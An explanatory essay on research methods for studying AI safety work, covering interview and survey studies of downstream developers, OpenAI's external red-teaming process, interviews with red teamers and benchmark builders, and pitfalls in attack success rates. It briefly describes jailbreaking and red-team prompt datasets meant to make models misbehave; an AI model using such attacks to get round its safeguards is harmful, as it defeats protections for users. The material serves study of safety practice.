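# How AI safety engineering is studied in practice: interviews, experiments and inside access to AI companies

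## What it means to study safety work, and the methods used

AI safety engineering is the work developers do to try to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It includes hazard analysis (a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before anything has gone wrong), testing, monitoring, release decisions and incident response. It also includes red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the fault. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, describe this work in public documents. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report published with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. A much smaller body of research examines how people do this work in practice.

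A company's safety work can differ from its written policy when a launch date is near. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a written policy of testing new models for catastrophic risks before release. That spring it invited employees to the launch party for GPT-4o before testing had begun, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal carried. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, the company then squeezed the tests into a single week, and a member of its own preparedness team conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". Because OpenAI did test the model, anyone who checked only whether it had done the tests its policy required would have found no problem.

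The documented process is the safety work that a company's policies, frameworks and reports describe, while actual practice is the work people do. The two can differ without anyone being at fault. A team may skip a written step because it makes no sense for the system it is working on, and engineers also do careful work that nobody writes down.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers in older industries distinguish "work as imagined", the assumptions people hold about how someone should do a job, from "work as done", which is how people do it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics, specifically a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge. For much of the time since, he writes, managers assumed the imagined version was right and treated departures from it as inefficiency. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined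 and Work-as-Done*, compare the two without insisting that either is correct.

Hollnagel attributes the gap to the fact that every procedure assumes certain working conditions, and those conditions change. When people plan their own day, they notice the mismatch quickly and adjust. When they plan for others, at a distance and months ahead, they get little feedback. The second situation seems to fit a lab whose policy staff write a framework well before its engineers know what the next model can do. Hollnagel advises finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. He was writing for people in aviation, though, and in AI testing the acceptable limits are often unclear.

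In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argued that safety researchers kept producing methods but hardly ever checked whether they worked. One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Researchers had spent twenty years refining safety cases, and regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power relied on them, yet there was almost no research on whether they made systems safer. Rae and his colleagues asked other safety researchers to study ordinary work in preference to accidents, to observe it directly, and to describe it before prescribing changes. They openly present the paper as opinion, and they chose the examples themselves.

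In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) responded to a call to study safety work by interviewing people about hazard analysis in AI. One interviewee had invented a hazard-analysis method and tried to introduce it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's timeline.

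### Asking people

The simplest way to learn about someone's work is to ask them. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions and can follow up on the answers. Martelaro and colleagues spoke to eight people for half an hour each, asked how hazard analysis worked in their organisations, and had prompts ready for points that did not come up. Interviews can reveal reasons and relationships that a spreadsheet of hazards would not record. For example, one interviewee mentioned that a designer on the team usually had no part in hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

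To get from talk to findings, researchers usually transcribe the recordings and code them. They attach a short label, such as "no time" or "afraid of liability", to each relevant passage and then group the labels into themes. Two readers can label the same passage differently, so careful teams have a second person code part of the material and report how well the two agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

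κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Martelaro and colleagues took notes and pulled out the comments they found insightful, a looser method that is reasonable in a first exploration.

In interviews, people tend to present their own work in a good light, forget the routine parts, and answer only what they are asked. Martelaro and colleagues planned to ask what is different about hazard analysis for AI systems and what frustrates people most about hazard analysis. Both questions assume there is a difference or frustration to report. Rae and colleagues go further and argue that interviews show what practices mean to people, not what the practices are. That seems too strict for AI companies, where interviews may be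 the only evidence available. An engineer who admits to skipping a test is also speaking against their own interest, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

A survey puts the same questions to many people, so it can estimate how common an opinion or a reported habit is. Its evidence is still self-report, which is what people say about their own work. Because the wording is fixed, the researcher also cannot discover if half the respondents mean something different by "red teaming". Rae and colleagues are especially critical of surveys in which safety staff grade their own organisation's safety management, since statistical analysis cannot turn the answers into observations. Researchers should count things directly where they can, instead of relying on survey answers.

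### Watching, counting and reading

Observation means sitting with a team, in meetings and at desks, and noting what happens. Rae and colleagues want researchers to combine it with interviews, to compare what people did with what they later say they did. Observation takes so much time that researchers can study only a small number of teams, and people may be more careful than usual with a stranger in the room.

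In a think-aloud session, a participant says what they are thinking while they do a task. The researcher can hear why an engineer dismisses a warning, which they couldn't learn from watching the screen alone. But talking slows people down and can lead them to justify choices they would otherwise make by habit. They also often don't mention the steps they have practised most.

Usage logs automatically record what people or AI agents did on a computer system, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or tact. A researcher can use them to see how many tests ran, on what date, and how long a reviewer had a request open before approving it. If a reviewer approved a request after four seconds, however, the researcher cannot tell why from the log. The reviewer may have read the change elsewhere beforehand, or may not have read it at all. Logs also omit conversations away from the computer, and the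 company that owns the logs decides which logs an outsider gets.

Document analysis is the systematic reading of policies, system cards and reports, usually against a fixed list of questions. It needs nobody's permission, and anyone can repeat it. It is good for establishing what a company promised, what it published and when. In *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, for example, a critic checks Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. The critic compares this requirement with what Anthropic had published by 7 April 2026, the day it announced its model Mythos. Companies sometimes make such comparisons themselves. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy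 clauses, reproduces Anthropic's admission that it finished one round of evaluations three days past its three-month interval.

Another Anthropic document shows the limits of the method. In February 2026 the company published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. It later found that its bioweapon filters had been off on platforms where contractors chat with the models to provide feedback, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. The staff who wrote the February report had not considered those platforms, so readers could not have found the problem in it. Anthropic raised its rating for that period from very low to low, and thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

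A case study combines several of these sources to examine one team, company or event in its real setting, so the researcher can check one source against another. Rae and colleagues complain that safety researchers often use the term for a worked example, in which they apply their own method to a problem they picked. The events in a real case study would have happened without the researcher. Such a study can trace how a deadline led to a dropped test, but it cannot establish how often deadlines have that effect. The companies that let a researcher in may well be the ones with the least to hide.

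### Experiments, and who takes part in them

None of these methods is well suited to finding out whether a practice causes better results. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers who use a hazard-analysis technique find 12 hazards on average and those who do not find 8. If the engineers who use it are mostly experienced and would have found 11 without it, the technique adds one hazard and experience accounts for the other three. This distortion is called selection bias, and it arises when the people or tasks in a group differ systematically from those left out of it.

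A controlled experiment deals with the problem by assigning people at random, for instance by coin toss, to use the method or work without it. The two groups then tend to have similar proportions of experienced engineers, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the method is the likely cause. With only ten people in each group, chance can still put most of the experts in one group, so an experiment's size matters as much as its design.

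Random assignment does not make the participants typical. They may all be volunteers, or students. External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those in the study, and it needs a separate argument. Rae and colleagues list several things that can change when a safety method leaves the researcher's hands:

- whether practitioners or researchers apply it;
- whether its inventor applies it, or someone with a short training;
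- whether the example is typical or specially chosen;
- how much time there is, and how complete the information is.

A field experiment takes place in a real or realistic working setting, which narrows some of these differences but usually gives researchers less control. The method that the company in Martelaro and colleagues' interviews turned down might have done well in an experiment, but the team didn't have time to use it.

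### How much a small sample can miss

If none of a study's interviewees follows a practice, that is weak evidence that nobody does. Suppose 10% of practitioners run a formal hazard analysis before every release, and a researcher draws interviewees at random. Each interviewee has a 0.9 chance of not running one, so the chance that none of 17 does is 0.9^17, or about 17%. The chance is 59% with 5 interviewees and 43% with 8, the number Martelaro and colleagues had. The researcher would need 29 to bring it below 5%. Zero out of 17 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true share up to about 16%.

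Interview samples are rarely random, though, which can raise the chance of missing a practice. Martelaro and colleagues recruited eight of the 37 people they approached through personal connections and referrals, and think their participants were probably already inclined to think about hazards. If the 10% in the earlier example follow an embarrassing practice and are therefore half as willing as others to be interviewed, they would make up about 5% of interviewees, and the chance of missing them in 17 interviews would rise from 17% to 40%. People who refer one another may also share an employer or training, in which case 17 interviews would provide fewer than 17 independent views.

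Researchers who rely on interviews reply that they want to find the range of reasons and situations, not estimate how common each one is. One credible account, they argue, is enough to establish that something happens. That is a fair defence as long as nobody uses a dozen interviews to make claims about "most developers".

### How little of this research exists

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives a rough count of the methods used in AI safety research, though its main subject is the field's neglect of harm to Black communities. It covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, of which 2,182 counted as safety papers. Human studies were among the methods in 1.1% of the safety papers, or about two dozen, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. The share of safety papers that used data from participants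 was also 1.1%. Automated metrics were used in 94% of safety papers, evidence from deployed systems in 0.8% and audits in 0.4%.

Some of those two dozen papers may not be about developers. An experiment on how chatbot users react to a warning would get the same label, and Silva does not count studies of developers separately.

Language models classified the papers in two stages. In the first, a model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to keep doubtful papers, and 3,172 remained as safety candidates. In the second, a related model removed the papers in which safety was a side issue and labelled the methods and evidence in the remaining 2,182. As a check, Silva ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. One author then reviewed the 131 labels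 on which the two models differed and chose the original label in 96 cases.

The weakest step was deciding whether safety was central enough to a paper to include it. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but most papers pass, so much of that agreement would occur by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.46. Silva gives no agreement figure for the method labels, on which the 1.1% depends. The count also misses any study of people that a paper's abstract does not mention. The definition of safety is narrow, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk.

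The count's main limitation is the choice of venues. The ten conferences do not include those on human-computer interaction or software engineering, where studies of developers often appear, and the corpus leaves out journals, workshops and preprints. The count therefore doesn't cover all research on safety work, but it is decent evidence that, at the conferences that publish most peer-reviewed technical safety research, very few researchers study people.

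### Why frontier labs are hard to study

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind and 11 other companies have followed. Even a study of all twelve would therefore be small. The teams that run a particular kind of safety test can be small too, so a quotation with a job title attached may be enough to identify the speaker.

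Confidentiality agreements often bind staff who would like to talk, and employers are nervous about the subject because a record of which risks a company knew about can matter in court. Two of the eight people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed asked to see the questions beforehand to make sure they had approval to speak. The interviewees worked mostly in industry and consulting, and the researchers had reached them through personal contacts. Researchers who write to a frontier lab without knowing anyone there will probably get less cooperation.

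There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Details of a test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone who wants to build a weapon, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. For such reasons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact the risk reports it publishes. Companies sometimes let chosen outsiders see more. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

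Much of what the public knows about practice inside the labs has therefore come from newspapers. The people who described the GPT-4o launch asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a similar account from the Financial Times, in which people involved in testing said that GPT-4 was tested for six months and a later model, o3, for only days. These accounts are valuable, but they suffer from selection bias as much as any interview study does, because staff who thought a week of testing was plenty had little reason to contact a reporter.

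## Interviews with developers who build products on AI models

Developers outside the frontier labs are easier to reach than the people inside them. Many are downstream developers, who build software on models that someone else trained. For example, a developer might download a language model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, fine-tune it (train it further) on a bank's customer enquiries, and use it to run a chatbot. The developer may know very little about the original model's training data, but will have to deal with the complaints if the chatbot invents a fee or reveals a customer's balance.

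Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked developers who build products on AI models what worries them, what they do about it and what gets in their way. A revised version of the paper, which replaces "AI Safety" in the title with "AI Failures", draws on 16 interviews, a survey of 86 practitioners and 874 reported incidents. Other researchers had already interviewed developers about the related subject of fairness in AI and heard about many of the same obstacles.

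### Earlier interviews about fairness

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. Academic researchers at the time mostly worked on algorithms that correct for bias in a fixed dataset, whereas most of the interviewees' teams wanted to change the data. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of those (roughly 41 people) had collected more training data. Teams often learned of a problem from customers or the press. A software engineer said you had to release the model and "then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

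Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, then ran workshops in which participants marked up a draft fairness checklist with notes and coloured dots. Fairness work mostly depended on individuals who cared about it, and these people worried that speaking up would harm their careers. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Many hoped a checklist would make it normal to raise a concern, but some expected colleagues to tick the boxes without thinking, as they had seen happen with security checklists. The workshops are good evidence of what people wanted from a checklist, but not of whether it would make products fairer, because Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried it with teams.

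Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations about "responsible AI", industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, accountability and related matters. Most organisations acted only after bad press or under pressure from regulators, and it was often unclear whose job the work was. Eleven of the 26 did it on top of their official role, and some of them struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

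Later research has mostly supported these findings about organisations. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ali and others of 25 people promoting AI ethics inside technology companies again found that teams were unstable and the work had low priority. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites both the checklist workshops and Rakova's interviews when it says that people may ignore tools that do not fit their workflow and incentives, but this citation is not new evidence. Madaio, Chen and colleagues followed up on the checklist research in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, which looked at how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own product, since general-purpose resources may not be specific enough to use.

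Developers' control over training data has changed more than their employers have. In Holstein's survey, 65% of respondents said their team had some control over data collection. Developers who build on an existing model can choose the data they use for fine-tuning, but they cannot change what the original model learned from, so they can only partly use the most popular remedy of 2018, which was to change the training data.

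### Who took part in the 2025 study

Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 Hugging Face users, most of whom belonged to companies or non-profits with more than 50 members on the site. Seventeen booked an interview and 13 attended. The reported response rate of 2.55% is based on bookings, and the rate based on attendance was 1.9%. The researchers added five developers from their own professional network, for a total of 18 participants, and paid each $20.

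The revised paper omits two interviewees whose answers had not been useful. Both worked on open-source projects, and only one open-source developer remains on the list of participants. The paper still reports that "several" open-source developers release their software as it is and rarely go back to user feedback. Some of the remaining participants may have open-source projects on the side, but the evidence for the claim is weak.

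Each interview took about an hour and followed the life of a product, from choosing a model through development and testing to deployment and maintenance. At each stage, the interviewer asked about the participant's experience, worries, practices and obstacles. Two researchers developed the first codes together from two transcripts, and one of them then coded the rest. No new subthemes appeared after the thirteenth interview, which researchers call saturation. This suggests that they had heard the common answers among people willing to talk to them, but it isn't evidence about the 650 people who did not book an interview.

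For the survey, the researchers recruited 130 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed 27 for lack of experience, 15 for unconvincing descriptions of their projects and two for failing attention checks. The remaining 86 answered 43 questions based on themes from the interviews.

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms with links to news coverage. Two researchers labelled all 874 incidents with the worries interviewees had described. After two practice rounds, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, which is good for this kind of task.

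### What "AI safety" meant to the interviewees

Near the start, interviewers asked, "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?" without defining the term. The downstream developers talked about faults in their own products, whereas people at a frontier lab would often think of catastrophic misuse or AI systems that escape human control. One developer wanted a model's answers to be inoffensive and within local law. Another worried about privacy and hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. A third listed stolen data, racist output, hallucination, bugs in code copied from a language model, and jailbreaking, where users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Unreliability in general was also a common worry.

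This reading is sensible for developers whose customers will notice a racist answer long before they notice a stranger kind of failure. It also means that when a downstream developer and a frontier lab both claim to test for safety, their work may have almost nothing in common.

Gao and colleagues say that participants arrived at this reading "organically", which is only partly true, because the interviewer steered them back towards concrete technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. The paper does not report how often this happened. The answers to the opening question are better evidence, since they came before most of the steering, and they suggest that participants thought of engineering faults first. The interviews are not evidence that these developers had few other worries. An interview organised around choosing, testing and deploying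 a model also invites engineering answers, whatever the interviewer calls the subject.

The change of title makes the study harder to repeat. In the first version, a sample question is about "potential AI safety issues" at the model selection stage. The revised version changes this to "potential AI failure issues", although the interviews had already taken place. The revised text explains that interviewers said "AI safety", but a researcher who copied the questions from its table would use different wording from the original interviews.

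The wording of a question affected what some product managers recalled in interviews by Holstein and colleagues. The interviewers left "fairness" undefined, giving a broad definition only to managers who asked for one. When managers could not recall any fairness problems, the interviewers asked whether "other surprising or unexpected issues" had come up. Some managers then realised they did have relevant experiences, which they had not thought of as fairness problems.

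The same could easily happen with safety. A developer asked about "AI safety" might leave out a model's made-up refund policy because they see it as an ordinary bug. Asked about "AI failures", they might leave out a scammer's use of the product, since the software worked as designed. Gao's team could have randomly given half the interviewees each wording, but with eight people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up. It would probably be more useful to ask developers about the last few things that went wrong, without labeling them, and then ask which they would call safety problems.

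### What developers did at each stage

Interviewees described far more work in the middle of a project than at the beginning.

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) | Included in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and model selection | Reading up on the model and its risks | 5 | No |
| Preparation and model selection | Examining what the datasets contain | 3 | No |
| Preparation and model selection | Working out what is sensitive for the product's users | 3 | No |
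| Development and testing | Testing for failures | 14 | Yes |
| Development and testing | Refining the model or system | 11 | Yes |
| Development and testing | Improving the quality of the data | 9 | Yes |
| Deployment and maintenance | Collecting user feedback | 9 | Yes |
| Deployment and maintenance | Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 | No |

A few developers were careful when choosing a model. One inspected the code that loads a model, in case it contained something malicious. Half of the interviewees trusted the supplier to some extent. One developer, who had noticed that many people choose Meta's models, said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Checking a model is difficult because documentation is often poor and the published benchmarks may not cover the product's task.

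Almost all the developers tested their products, but their methods varied widely. One put a few randomly chosen questions to the model and read the answers. Another used a second language model to grade the output, and a third sent low-scoring examples to human reviewers. A developer of speech recognition for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents and retrained the model on them. The main difficulty in testing was knowing when to stop. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Safeguards could also make a product slower or less accurate.

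After release, one developer received a notification for every prompt users sent. Another wanted a dashboard that would show failures before users complained. Customers' questions change over time, so a model that did well at launch can perform worse later even if nobody changes it. Developers had no agreed threshold for updating it.

Vague rules and a lack of money or staff were problems throughout. One company forbade any "untrusted third-party library" without saying which libraries it trusted. Company policy required one developer to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another's small team had only a verbal agreement that devices with sensitive data would stay in the office. Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for small companies and open-source projects. They concede that it cannot replace proper hazard analysis. It would also have to avoid the box-ticking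 that practitioners warned about in 2020.

### What people leave out about their employers

The survey covered eleven obstacles that came out of the interviews, such as missing benchmarks, unclear policies, poor documentation and a shortage of staff. The list doesn't mention managers who overruled safety concerns or developers who weren't interested in safety, though such people surely exist. The small sample may not have included any, but interviewees also have good reasons not to mention them, even to a researcher who promises anonymity.

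The interviewers' questions probably affected the answers too. Gao's interviewers asked what challenges developers faced in handling problems at each stage, and mostly heard about tools and resources. Rakova and colleagues asked directly about accountability, performance reviews and whether people had the autonomy to make decisions, and heard much more about managers. One data scientist had seen ethical concerns but said more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization". Many participants said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work.

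Even Rakova's interviewees were careful. The researchers recorded only 11 of the 26 interviews and took notes during the others, and several participants asked to check those notes before the researchers used them. Some interviewees' tone of voice changed when the questions turned to accountability or ethical tensions. A few left their organisations before the paper was finished.

Holstein and colleagues had trouble recruiting interviewees. Their contacts often declined, fearing that their company would be named in the press or that they would give away trade secrets. To reassure them, the researchers promised to destroy the recordings after transcription and to let interviewees review their quotes. Such promises probably bring in people who would otherwise refuse, but they also let interviewees withdraw their most revealing remarks.

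The resulting bias is probably toward motivated developers. Holstein's team deliberately approached product teams that had received bad press for unfairness, and thinks its interviewees may have been unusually motivated to fix it. If so, even motivated people ran into the obstacles they described. If the few Hugging Face users who spent an hour talking about safety were also unusually motivated, the average downstream developer does less about safety than the 16 in the study.

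### How well the survey supports the interviews

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are well aware of the risks but do too little about them early on. In the survey, 97% of respondents rated the content of fine-tuning data as a very or extremely important concern, and 96% said the same of the data used to train the original model. Yet only three of the 16 interviewees described examining a dataset's contents while preparing it.

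These figures come from different people, however. The interviewees described what they did, while the survey respondents said what was important. To keep the survey short, the researchers asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This excluded all three of the early checks, so the researchers didn't ask the 86 respondents whether they examine a model or its data before using it.

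Poor documentation tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated obstacle in the survey, averaging 4.26 out of 5. Yet writing clear documentation was among the things the same respondents did least, and between 24% and 34% gave it low priority, depending on the type of risk. They seem to want other developers to write documentation that they don't get round to writing themselves. Respondents also tested less often for misuse than for bad model behaviour (2.94 against 3.22 on a four-point scale), a moderate difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

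Gao's team also argues that developers pay too little attention to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a model's output to decide whom to lay off. Survey respondents rated this the least important of eight worries, at an average of 4.21 out of 5, but it featured in 30.9% of the incidents. The low rank is weak evidence for the team's argument, because all eight worries scored between 4.21 and 4.56, and 81% of respondents rated unintended use as very or extremely important, compared with 78% for harmful or biased output.

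The incidents are also a poor measure of what these developers should worry about. Half involved unreliable models, including self-driving cars that ran red lights. About 20% concerned systems whose failure could kill people or do serious damage, but only two of the 16 interviewees worked on such systems. Few incidents involved problems in training data, probably because a journalist can see a car run a red light but not a flawed dataset inside a company. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot link the incidents to the developers they interviewed.

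The survey brought out one problem that the interviews had mostly missed, a lack of monitoring systems. Only two of the 16 interviewees complained about it, but 85% of survey respondents agreed that it was a challenge. Some of that agreement may be politeness, as people tend to agree with statements they are shown. Many interviewees probably also had the problem but didn't think to mention it.

If so, some of the developers may also have read a model's documentation or looked through its data without mentioning it. The low counts for early checks would then partly reflect what came to mind in an hour's conversation. The researchers could have tested this by adding the three early checks to their survey. They asked about each practice three times, once for each type of risk, so the survey would have grown only from 43 questions to 52.

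## Interviews with red teamers and makers of safety benchmarks

The downstream developers in Gao and colleagues' study tested their products alongside their other work, whereas red teamers specialise in testing, as a job or a research subject. Benchmark developers write standard sets of test questions that anyone can run on a model. OpenAI has publicly described how it organises red teaming by outsiders. Researchers have also interviewed red teamers and benchmark developers, mostly at universities and other companies.

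### OpenAI's written process

OpenAI has asked outside experts to test its major models since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a red-teaming campaign into four steps, starting with the choice of testers. OpenAI staff make the first decisions about which risks to test, because they have seen the early results, and then look for people who know those subjects. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they focused more on misinformation and bias.

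Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will use. An early version without safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but some of the findings will be out of date once OpenAI adds safeguards. The released product is the most realistic version to test, but by then the public is using it too.

The testers then receive access to the model, instructions and a format for their reports. In an exploratory campaign they can look for whatever they like, while in a structured one OpenAI tells them which risks to test. They record their prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem and how serious they thought it was.

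Finally, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example in the reports. If none does, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. They can also turn the testers' prompts into an automated test, which is much cheaper to repeat than a campaign. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the testers' originals, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote prompts that broke its rules.

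Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this process. Results can go out of date when the model changes, campaigns are expensive, and testers may suffer psychologically from thinking like attackers and reading harmful content. They also write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. They don't say who at OpenAI decides whether a finding should delay a launch.

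### Who the researchers interviewed

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, WeChat and similar networks, and through referrals from participants. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two worked at firms that sell red teaming, two worked on government projects and five were university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience.

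The interviews lasted 26 to 102 minutes. Ren's team asked about a typical day, testing strategies, automated tools, how participants worked with other departments before and after finding a risk, and what employers did to protect testers' mental health. Two coders labelled a first batch of transcripts independently and settled their differences by discussion. The coding eventually produced 266 codes in 31 categories. The team reports no measure of agreement between the coders, such as kappa.

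In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts designed to make a language model misbehave. They identified 107 suitable people, ranked them by how widely others used their work, and invited 76. Twenty-two accepted, including 15 PhD students and a high school student. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, so the study is mainly about academic red teaming.

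The researchers read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions before the interview, then asked about the decisions behind them. This makes it harder for people to give an idealised account of their work. Ren's team had no comparable documents to check. The questions covered participants' motives, how they categorised harm and how they judged a model's answers. Both interviewers attended all 22 interviews and each coded half of them, using a shared list of codes.

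### What happens to a red team's findings

Red teamers usually pass their findings to a "blue team", which defends the system and often built it too. Eleven of Ren's participants said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it started just before release. Serious flaws are expensive to fix at that stage. One man at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win". Another outsourced tester and his colleagues found a flaw in a weather prediction system that the defenders could not repair. He said the managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

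These two accounts are the study's strongest evidence that managers suppress findings, and they may describe the same project. Both men talked about false weather or disaster alerts. One described a project with six red teamers, and the other belonged to a team of six. Ren and colleagues recruited participants partly by referral, so the two men could easily have worked together, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

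Other participants described a more ordinary handover. An in-house tester wrote up his results and sent them to the relevant departments with suggested improvements. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app said her team worked out where and how to fix the problems it found. Early results fell short of the release standards of Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure, and there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

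Some organisations restricted what testers looked for. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, so that regulators would go after another company.

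Most of the employers offered no formal psychological support. One participant said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". At one company, managers gradually moved reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats red teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, because their job involves repeatedly playing malicious people. On this view, employers are obliged to provide better support, and Ren's interviews suggest that many have not accepted that obligation.

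The academics in Alvarado Garcia's study, by contrast, struggled to recruit people to check results and found good language models expensive to run at scale. OpenAI banned one participant's lab from its API after the lab's red-teaming research triggered a terms-of-use warning.

### Borrowed datasets and unstable scores

Ten of Alvarado Garcia's 22 participants reused existing datasets, some because they had few alternatives and others because they wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers. Reusing a dataset also means adopting its creator's idea of what is harmful, which participants rarely questioned. One exception was a researcher who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular collection, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another complained that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, mostly contained rewordings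 of the same ones.

People who built their own datasets had to make similar choices. One team collected examples of social stigmas and kept the examples that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search for failures among an enormous number of possible prompts. One of their main measures was the attack success rate:

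attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

It is difficult to decide whether an attack has succeeded. A model sometimes refuses a request and then answers it anyway, or responds to a dangerous request with instructions that are fictional and useless. Many participants left the decision to another language model because there were so many answers. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. But another said these automated judges could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Eight participants had people check at least some of the answers, though most had no particular criteria for choosing those people. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming.

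*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that are not comparable. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time. A team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 5%. A team that tries each prompt ten times and counts a success if any attempt works will report about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), if the attempts are independent. A reader who compared the two figures might conclude that the second team's model was eight times as vulnerable, even if both teams had tested the same model.

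A success rate of zero can also mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses rare failures, which small tests are especially likely to miss. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a tester who tries 300 random prompts has a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

### Five developers of safety benchmarks

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of prompts with a way of scoring the answers. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia, and Li's team found them through its own contacts and social media. The interviewers asked how the developers used benchmarks, how they knew that a benchmark still measured what it was meant to measure, and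 what would make them update it. Three researchers coded the transcripts.

Benchmark developers often ask several people to rate whether an answer is harmful, and the raters frequently disagree. A developer of a mental health benchmark said even psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful in their own field. He held several training sessions and group discussions and had the experts label the data more than once. Another developer also saw disagreement as a problem the field should work harder to solve. A third thought the disagreement reflected real differences of opinion, since a stereotype in one country may not be one in another, and wanted benchmarks to include the full range of views.

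The second approach seems better for questions on which cultures differ, but it makes a single safety score harder to justify. Training raters until they agree also has a drawback, because high agreement then partly reflects the training, and another group of experts might have settled on different answers.

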